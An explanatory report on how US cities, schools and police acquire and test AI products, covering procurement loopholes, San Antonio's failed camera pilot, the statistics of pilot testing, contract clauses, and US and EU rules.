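In September 2026, the two largest American school districts responded to the uncertainty by restricting pupils' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, according to Education Week. The Los Angeles ban covers pupils of all ages, but it came with the district's policy on screen time, so uncertainty about learning may be only part of the reason.

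The GPT-4 experiment gives some support for keeping unrestricted chatbots away from pupils. The evidence against tutors that withhold answers is weaker. They did no measurable harm in Tennessee and may have helped in Sierra Leone. A district that bans them also learns nothing more about them. New York and Los Angeles each have hundreds of schools, so they could let some, chosen at random, use one of these tutors and keep the ban in the rest.

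## How US cities buy AI and what San Antonio learned from pilots

Few school districts or police forces can run a randomised trial like those of the AI tutors. Most rely on their purchasing rules to keep bad products out, and some pilot products first. Interviews with officials in seven US cities show that AI can reach departments by several routes that bypass those rules. San Antonio, Texas, has run pilots for years, and its experience shows which problems they can reveal and how easily people can misread the results.

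### How a city buys AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They studied how procurement, the formal process by which a public body chooses and contracts with a supplier, works when the product contains AI. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked each person to describe a typical purchase. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates when available. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves.

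A large purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, a document in which the city describes what it needs and invites vendors to bid. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Cities then negotiate a contract, which in some places the council must approve. They generally had to sign before they could use the product, because vendors kept it behind a paywall. Once problems appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

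### Purchases that skip the review

The interviewees described four ways for AI to arrive without a competition:

- An employee buys it with a city purchasing card, because the price is below the limit that would require bids.
- The vendor, a foundation or a university provides it free. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
- The city "piggybacks", which means adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
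- A vendor adds AI to software that the city already uses. Six interviewees had struggled to turn such features off.

The price of an AI product is a poor guide to the harm it can do, although a procurement director told researchers that price limits are meant to sort purchases by risk. San Antonio's *Smart Cities Roadmap* lists the city's 2023 limits: departments needed only quotes for purchases up to $3,000, and formal competition began above $50,000. At $309 a case, a detective could have ordered nine Cybercheck reports for $2,781, which is under the first limit. At $65 a month per officer, a police force could have given 64 officers Draft One for a year for $49,920, which is under the second. San Antonio also sends every technology project to a committee of its technology chiefs, whatever the price, but not every city has such a committee.

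Cities differ in who reviews a purchase. In one city, police and schools could buy technology without consulting the IT department, while in another, anyone who wanted new software had to request an IT review first. Without such a rule, the people responsible for AI may not know what their colleagues have bought. One employee said that their city had never purchased anything related to AI, but colleagues said that it had.

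Even a compulsory IT review normally covers only security, ease of use and whether the product fits the city's other systems. Reviewers rarely check the most important thing, how often the product gives the right answer, because they assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended. Three of the seven cities had therefore added a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

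*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the same research team, suggests cheap ways to find the rest. One city added a box to its purchasing software for employees to tick if a product involved AI, which sent the request to trained reviewers. Another surveyed its staff anonymously to learn which tools they were already using, and planned to draw on the answers for its AI rules. The guide also advises cities to make vendors disclose AI that they add later.

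These measures depend on departments following them. San Diego has an ordinance and a privacy board meant to give the public a say before the city signs contracts for surveillance technology. Axios' *San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal* (April 2026) reported that the police had signed a deal for more technology from Flock, the licence plate reader company, and that their plans included a pilot programme. A critic told Axios that the review process was meant to prevent exactly this kind of deal.

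### What officials ask and what vendors refuse to say

Some of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied ask vendors to fill in a standard questionnaire about a product's training data, testing and performance. Vendors often declined, saying the answers were their intellectual property. Three interviewees asked for accuracy figures broken down by group, such as race or sex, but did not get them. Two could not find out whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data.

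When a vendor withheld information, the outcome often depended on the official's authority. An IT director whom the researchers call Rebecca worked in a city whose council had made AI reviews compulsory. She rejected a purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary". In cities where reviewers could only advise, many purchases went ahead even though vendors had withheld similar information.

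Vendors' answers did not always help buyers. A privacy manager, "Jennifer", said her department asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the real results, but did not know what value would be good enough. Other buyers did not know what to ask. One team never discussed with the vendor that the chatbot it was buying might give wrong answers.

Vendors often stopped reporting on performance once a city had signed. In one city, officials wanted to know whether a gunshot detector was still working well, but the vendor gave them no results or advice on how to measure this, so they devised their own measures. Four interviewees described evaluating products themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job. Some vendors were more open. A drone company told one city where its drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of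 those places.

### What 19 interviews cannot show

The interviews are good evidence of how cities acquire AI, but they cannot show how common each route is. One official who bought AI on a purchasing card is enough to show that this route exists, and the researchers confirmed the spending limits in the cities' handbooks. The researchers conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside formal competition. This is plausible because many tools are free or cheap, but it relies on officials' accounts, since the study did not count purchases.

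The counts above also do not measure how often vendors refuse. The researchers let each person focus on the work they knew best, so someone who did not mention a refusal may not have been discussing that subject.

The sample also leaves out many of the buyers in this market. The researchers started with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to others. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. None worked in a police department or a school, and the researchers did not interview vendors, who might have explained some of the refusals differently. A police force with 20 officers probably has less help than these cities. Many of the cities were writing their first AI policies at the time of the interviews, so some have since changed their rules.

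### Advice without stopping points

British councils have plenty of official advice on buying AI, but most of it is hard to use. *Buying AI* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, law and policy on buying AI and similar systems for local government in England. These documents used more than 50 terms for benefits to society, including 14 for fairness, sometimes interchangeably and often without clear definitions. They gave councils little practical help with asking suppliers for the underlying data to test a product. The institute recommended that councils set measures of success when they buy a product and use them to check it later.

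*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a follow-up study, suggests that better documents would not be enough. It draws on interviews with people who buy, supply and regulate AI for English councils. Some said councils bought AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and keep up, and that staff lacked time for due diligence. Councils also ran pilots without telling one another, so several might pay to discover the same fault. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* has since given councils questions to ask suppliers about equality and data protection.

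American police chiefs heard similar warnings in a session called "Buyer Beware" at the International Association of Chiefs of Police's 2025 conference in Denver. According to Police1's *Law enforcement urged to proceed cautiously with AI procurement* (2025), the legal adviser Don Zoufal told them to cover AI in every new technology contract, because a product without AI today may have it later. Officials from the Texas Department of Public Safety, which keeps a list of more than 50 AI tools, advised asking other agencies about a product before signing. The session's checklist covers whether anyone has tested the system for accuracy, who will monitor it and who is accountable when it is wrong.

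These are sensible questions, but a police chief with no technical staff also needs to know which answers should end the purchase. The checklist does not include this, and a vendor can answer every question on it without giving a useful figure.

### San Antonio's pilots

San Antonio's innovation office went beyond asking questions and tested products itself. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) describes seven years of leading this work and nearly 30 pilots, including AI cameras, chatbots for residents and tools that help staff with purchasing. That total probably includes projects without AI. Royall said in 2023, in Smart Cities Connect's *An Interview with Emily Binet Royall*, that the team had already run nearly 30 "pilots and programs", and the city's roadmap lists information kiosks and an urban farm among its projects.

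Under the roadmap, a pilot team first asks residents and city staff what problem they need to solve, then checks the budget and the risks. It tests the product in a limited area, with a timeline and measures of success chosen in advance. At the end it writes a report, recommends what to do next and hands successful projects to the department that will run them. Royall says in *Redefining Smart*, an article in a magazine from the technology company Huawei, that the city paid for 10 to 15 prototypes a year from a modest fund. After a successful prototype, the vendor still had to bid against others for the contract.

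The best-documented AI pilot was the police department's, and it failed. In September 2024 the television station KSAT (2024) reported that the city had proposed $250,000 for a camera network along four blocks of Commerce Street, near the Alamo. Software would alert officers to events such as fights or gathering crowds. About a year later, Axios' *How the city of San Antonio is using AI* (2025) reported that police had found the AI was not very good at spotting what needed human attention. The city's chief information officer, Craig Hopkins, said that with "just about everything" the technology was "not really ready yet". He thought the city could keep experimenting for five years before making any big purchase. Newer software may do better, but the city would need to test it separately.

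### Why tools trained elsewhere failed

According to Royall, software that vendors had trained on closed campuses in Midwestern cities often failed on San Antonio's streets. Royall names no products and gives no error rates, but the explanation is plausible, because image-sorting software learns from examples that people have labelled and works best on similar scenes.

Suppose a program correctly identifies 95% of ordinary cars but only 60% of less common vehicles, such as food carts and pedal cabs. On a campus where 90% of vehicles are ordinary cars, it is right 91.5% of the time. On a downtown street where only half are, the same program is right 77.5% of the time. A vendor could truthfully report the 91.5% from the campus, but that figure would be a poor guide to how well the program would work downtown.

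Another problem with software that looks for unusual events is that what counts as unusual depends on the place. A crowd at ten at night may deserve an officer's attention on a campus, but near the Alamo it may be a tour group. Nobody has said whether this was why the Commerce Street cameras failed.

This also limits how far one city can rely on another's pilot. If San Antonio finds a product accurate, a small town in Maine still has to check it locally. Bad results are more useful to share, especially with the reason for them, because a fault such as insecure connections to other systems will probably turn up in every city. Cities can also share their test methods, which would save some of the duplicated work that Machirori and Studman found in England.

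### What a clean pilot proves

A pilot with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a product fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A product that fails one time in 20 therefore has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of getting through 60 trials without a failure. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a run this good less than 5% of the time. So after 60 trials without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 5%.

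In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate may still be about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the 5% threshold, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A school chatbot that answers 500 questions a week with a 5% failure rate gives 25 wrong answers a week. A district that asked it 60 questions and got 60 right answers has not ruled out that failure rate. One wrong answer among the 60 would raise the highest plausible rate to about 8%.

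The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sixty photographs of the same car in the same light are closer to one trial than to 60.

A buyer should not demand a perfect score. A product that fails 2% of the time may be good enough for many jobs, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 60 tests without a failure. If the buyer allows up to three failures in 60, that product passes 97% of the time, while one that fails 10% of the time passes only 14% of the time. The buyer has to set this limit before the trial, based on how much error the people affected could reasonably bear.

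### Planting rare events

For a product that detects something rare, only the rare events count as trials of detection. If 100,000 pupils walk through a school's weapons scanner during a pilot and none carries a weapon, the school has run no trials of whether the scanner finds weapons, so 3/*n* sets no upper limit on its miss rate.

The school therefore needs planted test cases, which are events that the testers stage so that they know the true answer. A police officer can carry a test weapon through the scanner 60 times, in different bags and pockets. The security director in Madera, California, arranged a smaller test of this kind. In San Antonio, actors could have staged fights on Commerce Street at times that only the testers knew. A police force could test a licence plate reader by putting its own cars' plates on the alert list and driving the cars past the cameras at night and in the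 rain.

Neither the staff who watch the alerts nor the vendor should know when the test cases will come. Staff would pay more attention than usual, and the vendor could adjust the settings for the day. Testers also tend to stage obvious events, so the results may overstate how well the product works, but a scanner that misses many obvious weapons will not do better with hidden ones.

### Better than what?

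An error rate means little unless the buyer knows how well staff do the job now. On a podcast from Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme, an official described testing an AI search tool beside a city's old website search. Of the users who gave feedback, 34% were satisfied with the AI tool, compared with 10% for the old search. The two cost about the same, so the city switched to the AI tool. Users can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so the city would also have needed to check a sample of answers.

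San José, California, tested software that looks for potholes and dumped rubbish in footage from cameras mounted on city vehicles. It flagged nearly 70% of problems before residents reported them, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) highlights 97% accuracy in detecting potholes. The 70% figure is more useful to a buyer because it shows what the city gains over relying on residents' reports. A count of the false reports that road crews had to check would make it more useful still.

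A city can compare two methods most fairly by running both on the same cases at the same time. A before-and-after comparison can credit the product with a change that would have happened anyway, as with Flock's claim about crime in Dayton. On Commerce Street, the police could have had an officer watch a sample of the same footage and counted what the officer and the software each noticed. The officer's time also matters. San Antonio's deputy city manager told council members that a full year of round-the-clock monitoring would cost about $1 million.

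Small differences take far more data to detect than large ones. Sixty ratings of each tool would be enough to tell 34% satisfaction from 10%, but a city would need more than 1,000 ratings of each to reliably tell 34% from 29%.

### Pilots as a sales method

Critics can object that a pilot is often the first stage of a sale. Vendors usually provide San Antonio's trials at little or no cost, and they can book sessions of up to an hour to pitch products to the city's team. According to the roadmap, prototypes often inform the later request for proposals. Rivals can bid, but a vendor whose product the city has tried may influence the requirements.

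City staff may also find it hard to drop a product they have put work into. By the end of a pilot, staff have learned the software, workers have mounted the equipment and an official has usually praised it in public. The city can't recover the time and money already spent, so they should not affect its decision. Some of the attachment is reasonable, though. If training staff on a rival product would cost $15,000, that is a real cost of switching, even though it favours the vendor that got in first.

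San Antonio's cameras give the objection some support. Police Chief William McManus told the city council that the AI "did not function" as it was supposed to, according to an opinion column in the San Antonio Current. That was the trial's main finding, but he said the police still intended to cover a far larger part of the city with cameras, with or without AI. This could be a good decision, because cameras without AI may still help detectives.

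Other pilots have ended without a contract. Police in Anchorage tried Draft One and did not buy it, and Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation dropped Cybercheck after a pilot. The Austin Chronicle reported that Austin, Texas, ended a licence plate reader pilot after public concern about misuse of the data. The newspaper had found that officers searched the database without the case numbers that department policy required. Nobody appears to have counted how many pilots lead to contracts, or how many of the products bought had failed their pilots.

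A city can protect itself by writing down, before the pilot starts, one main measure, the result that counts as a pass, and the date the vendor will switch the product off unless the council votes to keep it. The pilot then ends if nobody acts, whereas many free trials continue.

Choosing the measure early matters because a pilot produces many numbers. Suppose a city tracks ten unrelated measures and the product affects none of them. If each measure has a one-in-20 chance of showing a difference by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. An official who wants to keep the product can then present that one as the result.

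The Commerce Street plan was looser. McManus told KSAT that the first phase would last "I want to say for a year", and that expansion would depend on what the police saw happen. He is not reported to have named a result that would count as failure. Another city trial, which applied AI to traffic cameras, was meant to give officials "a better understanding" of what leads to accidents, according to the City of San Antonio's *Can we apply artificial intelligence to traffic camera feeds*. Almost any result could meet that aim. The city also hoped the trial would replace its separate collection of road data, which is a much better test because officials can compare the two sets of counts.

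Written criteria help only if someone enforces them. The department that wanted the product can set a low pass mark or argue afterwards that the test was unfair. An auditor or a council committee should agree on the criteria in public and judge the result. Officials should also get credit for ending a bad pilot. Royall told Smart Cities Dive that the city measured success partly by how many pilots the team launched, along with their outcomes and effect on spending. Counting launches gives an office some incentive to start unnecessary trials.

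### A due-diligence sequence for a small buyer

A school secretary, police sergeant or landlord can follow the steps below without technical training. The cheapest steps come first, so that buyers can reject a bad product before spending much on it.

| Step | What to do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem | Write down what is going wrong now, how often, and what it costs. | Nobody can name a problem that the product would reduce. |
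| 2. Approval | Find out who must review the purchase, even if the product is free. | The plan works only if the purchase avoids that review. |
| 3. Evidence | Ask who tested the product, on whom and where. Ask how many real cases it misses in 100, and how many harmless ones it flags in 1,000. | The vendor calls the figures proprietary, or offers only one overall accuracy figure. |
| 4. Data | Ask in writing what information leaves the building, who keeps it and whether the vendor trains on it. | The vendor will not answer in writing, or will not let you opt out of training. |
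| 5. Customers | Get the full customer list. Call two that you choose and one that left. Check the vendor's finances. | The vendor will not give the list, or former customers say that it did not work. |
| 6. Mistakes | Ask how a pupil, suspect or tenant will learn of an error, who will correct it and who will pay. | The vendor and the buyer each expect the other to deal with it. |
| 7. Planted cases | Run at least 60 test cases with known answers, at the settings you will use every day. | The product fails more often than the limit you set, or the vendor forbids the test. |
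| 8. Pilot | Run it beside the current method, with a pass mark and an end date. | It does no better than the current method, or staff cannot keep up with its errors. |

The third step calls for counts because they address Jennifer's difficulty with R-squared. A buyer who cannot judge a statistic can still estimate the number of false alerts per day by multiplying the share of harmless cases flagged by the number of cases in a day. A school principal knows better than an engineer whether the staff can handle that many.

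A landlord can complete the first six steps for a tenant score but will struggle with the last two, because there is no quick way to plant a test applicant whose future payments are already known. Landlords therefore have to rely mostly on the vendor's evidence in step 3. A score that no outsider has checked against real payment records should not go past that step.

The sequence will sometimes reject a good product because the company selling it is new and has no former customers to call or outside test to show. The buyer can make an exception for a low-risk product and go straight to planted cases, as long as the product makes no decisions about people during the test. An AI tool that suggests grammar corrections does not need 60 staged trials. Eslami and colleagues recommend sorting products by risk so that reviewers have time for the dangerous ones.

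Stopping is also easier for a buyer with alternatives. Royall's team found that San Antonio, the seventh-largest city in the country, had too little market power on its own to make the AI requirements it put into large purchases work. A vendor may refuse to give error counts to a small school district, which will then have to go without the product or join with other buyers whose combined business the vendor wants.

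## Contract templates and purchasing rules for AI

A small school district that cannot make a vendor hand over its error counts can copy contract terms from stronger buyers or rely on a rule that requires someone to test the product. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, publishes a vendor questionnaire and a model contract. The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in two memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI, a category that includes some software for schools and police.

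| | GovAI Coalition templates | M-25-21 and M-25-22 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Nobody. The vendor describes any tests it has run. | The federal agency that will use the AI | The vendor |
| Before what moment? | Before signing, if the buyer asks then | Before the agency starts using it | Before it goes on sale or into use |
| On whose data? | The vendor's | The agency's own cases, where possible | The vendor's, which must suit the place and people it is for |
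| Who sees the result? | The buyer, and often the public | The agency; the public sees a list of AI uses | Regulators on request; buyers get accuracy figures |
| What follows from failure? | Nothing, unless the contract says so | The agency must stop using it or grant a waiver | The vendor must fix or withdraw it, and may face a fine |
| Whom does it bind? | Only those who sign | Federal agencies | Vendors selling in the EU and organisations using AI there |

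### The GovAI Coalition's questionnaire

San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 with about 50 agencies, after vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By June 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members at 900 agencies, according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026). The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form for vendors to describe what their product does, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The coalition also offers a model vendor agreement, and agencies can borrow and edit all its documents. The terms bind a vendor only if an agency puts them in a contract and the vendor signs it.

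Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten officials. In 21 of the FactSheets, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as word error rate. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer could not check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none had used a public dataset that would let buyers compare products. One answered the question about performance by claiming a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time, the kind of claim that Manchester's trial of Draft One did not support.

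Vendors said little partly because they expected that competitors could get anything they wrote to a government through a public records request. Small companies without lawyers worried most about this. Some vendors had also built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that model was trained on.

The researchers worked alongside the coalition, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its form. The vendors in the sample had agreed to fill it in, and those that refused would probably have disclosed less. The coalition's review mainly checks that the answers are complete. An official could easily file a complete form as evidence, though it usually contains only a vendor's claims or, at best, the vendor's own test.

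Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the form alone, and advise buyers to treat the answers as the start of a conversation. For example, when one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, a buyer could ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software.

San José's privacy office sorts each purchase request by risk and approves low-risk ones quickly. For high-risk requests, it assesses the likely impact and requires a FactSheet. Security and privacy staff review the FactSheet, and the city then tests the product and monitors it. Kim and Kesari note that the city did this with existing staff and no dedicated budget, but a school district with one IT technician may have nobody to assign to this work.

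### What federal agencies have to do

The budget office issued both memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and then had to stop using any system that fell short unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

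M-25-21 also covers vendors who claim that everything is proprietary. An agency that cannot see the code or the data can still run test cases through the product and check the answers. The same approach would have worked for Cybercheck.

M-25-22, which covers purchasing, bars vendors from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. It also directs agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor performance and that require the vendor to warn them before adding new AI features.

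A federal agency's test is independent of the vendor, but the agency may want the product to pass. The chief AI officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Outsiders can see only that an agency uses a system or has waived a rule, which is usually not enough information to judge the test.

The memoranda bind the Justice Department but not cities, school districts or landlords, so a city police force can buy the same product as the Justice Department without following them. Kim and Kesari suggest that states model their own rules on M-25-21, which could extend similar requirements to local buyers.

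### The EU's duties and their new dates

The AI Act requires a company to test a high-risk system before selling it in the EU, using measures and pass marks it has set beforehand. The test data must suit the people and places the system is meant for, which would address San Antonio's problem with software trained on Midwestern campuses. The buyer receives accuracy figures with the instructions. Regulators can demand the underlying documents, order a product off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

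For education and most police uses, however, the Act lets the company certify its own compliance, with no outside assessor checking it before the sale. The threat of a fine still gives the company a reason to be honest.

The duties also cover only the uses that the Act lists. These include evaluating school exams (Euronews, 2025), so San Diego's grading tool would probably count as high-risk. Weapons scanners and licence plate readers probably would not, because they examine objects and vehicles. A European school could therefore buy a scanner like Evolv's without any of this protection.

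The EU planned to start the high-risk duties in August 2026 but delayed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for listed uses, including education and policing, now start on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. Those for high-risk AI built into other products start on 2 August 2028.

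Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed the technical standards first, because those turn the law's general requirements into working procedures. That is reasonable, since a vendor can't easily pass a test that nobody has defined. But the delay leaves European schools and police forces to ask for the evidence themselves for another 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, which may make bias testing easier.

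### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law came closest to an American version of the EU's approach. It covered high-risk AI in decisions about matters such as housing and education, so it would probably have applied to tenant scores. It would have required reasonable care from vendors and users, as well as yearly impact assessments.

The law never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April 2026. According to the legal news site LawFuel, this was the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law. The department argued that the law's provisions on diversity treated people differently because of protected characteristics. On 27 April a judge froze enforcement at the parties' joint request. The legislature then passed a replacement by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May, six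 weeks before the original was due to take effect.

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

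The replacement also changes how vendors and users share liability. The old law made them jointly liable, so either could have had to pay for the whole harm. Under the new law, each is liable only for its own share of the fault, and a vendor is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Rejected tenants in Colorado will be more likely to learn that software played a part, but the new law doesn't require an impact assessment that might show beforehand how often the software rejects good tenants.

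### Clauses that move risk to the vendor

Where no law requires a test, a buyer has to write one into the contract, and few seem to do so. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency provisions, such as audit rights, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability provisions, including tests for bias. The last group comes to about 90 provisions, so at least 120 of the 215 contracts had none. The percentages understate how much a single strong clause can matter, because it is only one of about 18 provisions in the average contract.

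Seven clauses decide most of who pays when a product fails. Six of them help the buyer, and the liability cap helps the vendor.

- An acceptance test makes payment depend on the product passing a trial that both sides agreed beforehand. Michigan bought software that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. About 93% of its accusations were wrong, so checking 30 of them by hand would have turned up about 28 mistakes.
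- A performance warranty promises a result and a remedy. A chatbot company might promise that at least 95 of every 100 answers, picked at random and marked by the school district, will be correct, and refund the month's fee if they are not.
- A notice clause makes the vendor announce changes to its model. With 30 days' notice of a change like Google's in the middle of the Sierra Leone trial, a district could rerun its own test questions first.
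- An audit right lets the buyer, or a tester it chooses, examine the product and its records. With one, a city could hand a Flock camera to IPVM, the testing outlet that Flock turned away.
- An indemnity makes the vendor cover claims by other people. If a rejected applicant sues a landlord over a tenant score, the screening company pays the landlord's damages and legal costs.
- A liability cap limits what the vendor can owe in total, for example to one year's fees.
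- Exit without penalty lets the buyer leave early and stop paying. Some schools with Evolv scanners had no such clause and could leave only because of the FTC's order.

An acceptance test covers only the version the buyer tested. The notice clause should therefore let the buyer repeat the test after a change and end the contract if the new version fails. Washington, DC, has put some of this into its rules. Its *AI Procurement Handbook* has sections on evaluating performance and on changes to the technology after the contract is awarded.

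The clauses also have to cover subcontractors. Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions* describes a city that hires a planning firm, which hires another company to grade the streets with AI. When a council member asks why the wealthiest neighbourhoods come first for repairs, neither the city nor the planning firm can explain, because neither built the model, so a right to audit only the planning firm would not help.

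### How a low cap empties an indemnity

Many buyers already have an indemnity, since Kim and Kesari count such clauses as boilerplate. Its value depends on the contract's cap on the vendor's liability. Sumner, Washington, pays about $39,000 a year for its Flock cameras. Suppose a contract at this price contained a full indemnity but capped the vendor's total liability at one year's fees. If a misread plate led to a settlement like Brandon Upchurch's $35,000 in Toledo, the indemnity could cover it, leaving about $4,000 for any other claims.

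Suppose that officers injure a driver after a false alert, a court awards $600,000, and the city spends $150,000 on lawyers. The indemnity covers all $750,000, but the cap limits the vendor's share to $39,000, about 5%, and the city pays the other $711,000. A cap set at the fees paid would be zero during a free pilot, when the product is least tested.

If an indemnity covers only harm that the product alone caused, a vendor can point out that the officers used the force, as Flock could in Toledo. Even an uncapped indemnity is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt, as AllHere did.

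Vendors have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. A company that earns $39,000 a year from a town can't accept unlimited liability for what the town's officers do with an alert without charging far more. A buyer can ask for a separate, higher cap on the indemnity, perhaps $1 million, backed by the vendor's insurance. An insurer that has to cover false alerts may also demand the error counts that the town could not get.

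### Buying together

Few towns can negotiate such terms alone. In cooperative purchasing, one public body runs the bidding and others buy under the resulting contract. American states already buy much of their AI this way. Of more than 600 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center compiled in 2023, more than four in five went through one platform, NASPO ValuePoint, which is run by an association of state purchasing officials.

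Emily Royall, who led San Antonio's pilots and now co-chairs the GovAI Coalition's procurement committee, wants cities to add shared benchmarks, which are standard tests with a pass mark, to these contracts. She points out that cities already buy water treatment chemicals and emergency equipment that independent laboratories check against clear standards, but that no such system exists for AI. In Planning Magazine, she compares a benchmark to the measured surface condition that a city can require of a road.

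Towns that buy together can share the cost of testing. Suppose that a thorough test of a licence plate reader costs $200,000. A town that spends $39,000 a year on cameras would never pay for it, but 100 such towns could do so for $2,000 each. Together they would also bring the vendor $3.9 million a year, which gives it a good reason to provide a camera for testing. If the contract adds the cost of the test to each town's price, no town can wait for the others to pay.

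Pooling can also spread a mistake, because every government that joins a contract gets the terms the first one negotiated, including any gaps. The contracts in the 2023 dataset ran for seven years on average, so if the lead state fails to require a test, dozens of governments may go without one for that long. Shared benchmarks don't replace local tests either.

The GovAI Coalition does not yet have the power of a joint buyer, because each of its 900 agencies still makes its own purchases. A vendor can ignore one village's FactSheet and sell to the next village. The coalition gains leverage only if its members refuse to buy outside it, and local councils may not want to give up the choice to buy on their own.

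Requirements can also favour large vendors. If tests and paperwork cost $100,000, that is $200 per customer for a company with 500 customers and $20,000 for a company with five. Royall says that San Antonio's procurement already favoured large vendors, but she expects shared benchmarks to help small ones, because passing a single test would let them sell to many cities. Kim and Kesari likewise think that standard terms help companies that have no staff for dealing with governments. Small companies could plausibly benefit if buyers pay for the test and judge only the product's errors. Kansas's proposed school grants had conditions that only ZeroEyes met, and those conditions did not measure accuracy.

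Kim and Kesari also propose that states require fact sheets for every award and renewal, under the principle "no test, no renewal". Kuehnert and colleagues' results suggest that testing matters much more than the fact sheet. If the sheets were compulsory, vendors would leave fewer fields blank, but they could fill them in with the same claims about internal testing.

### Los Angeles and its Flock contract

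The Los Angeles police let a three-year contract with Flock expire on 11 July 2026, a step few buyers can take, and lost access to the city's 138 Flock cameras. The department had asked Flock to re-examine the contract's language on how it collected and used data, according to ABC7's *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026). Civil liberties and immigrant rights groups feared that the data could reach federal immigration agents. *LAPD Seeks New Flock Safety Deal After Data-Sharing Concerns* (2026) reports that the department wanted a new contract that would give the city ownership of the data and forbid Flock to share it with outsiders.

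Los Angeles could refuse partly because it also used plate readers or related services from Axon and Motorola Solutions. A small town with only Flock cameras would have had to stop reading plates.

Three days after the contract expired, the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, approved recommendations from its inspector general, described in MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The city would pause new cameras and contracts until it had heard from the public. If the department kept using plate readers, the commission would have to approve every vendor contract, whatever the price, which would end the practice of using small purchases to stay under a spending limit. The department would also audit access to the data every year and document each traffic stop that began with an alert.

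The dispute was about data, not accuracy. The inspector general reviewed two months in 2025 and credited alerts with 68 stops, 74 arrests and the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles. A police commander called the cameras "a proven public safety tool". Those figures leave out false alerts, so they cannot show how many drivers the police stopped by mistake. If officers document every stop, the city will be able to count the mistaken ones.

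In September, ten weeks after the department dropped another vendor, the commission approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon for a much larger bundle of products. According to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026), it includes more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras that read plates, along with body cameras, Tasers, video storage and Draft One, which officers are to start receiving in January. Officials said that the contract would be the template for all plate-reader vendors and that they had tightened their rules on keeping and sharing data.

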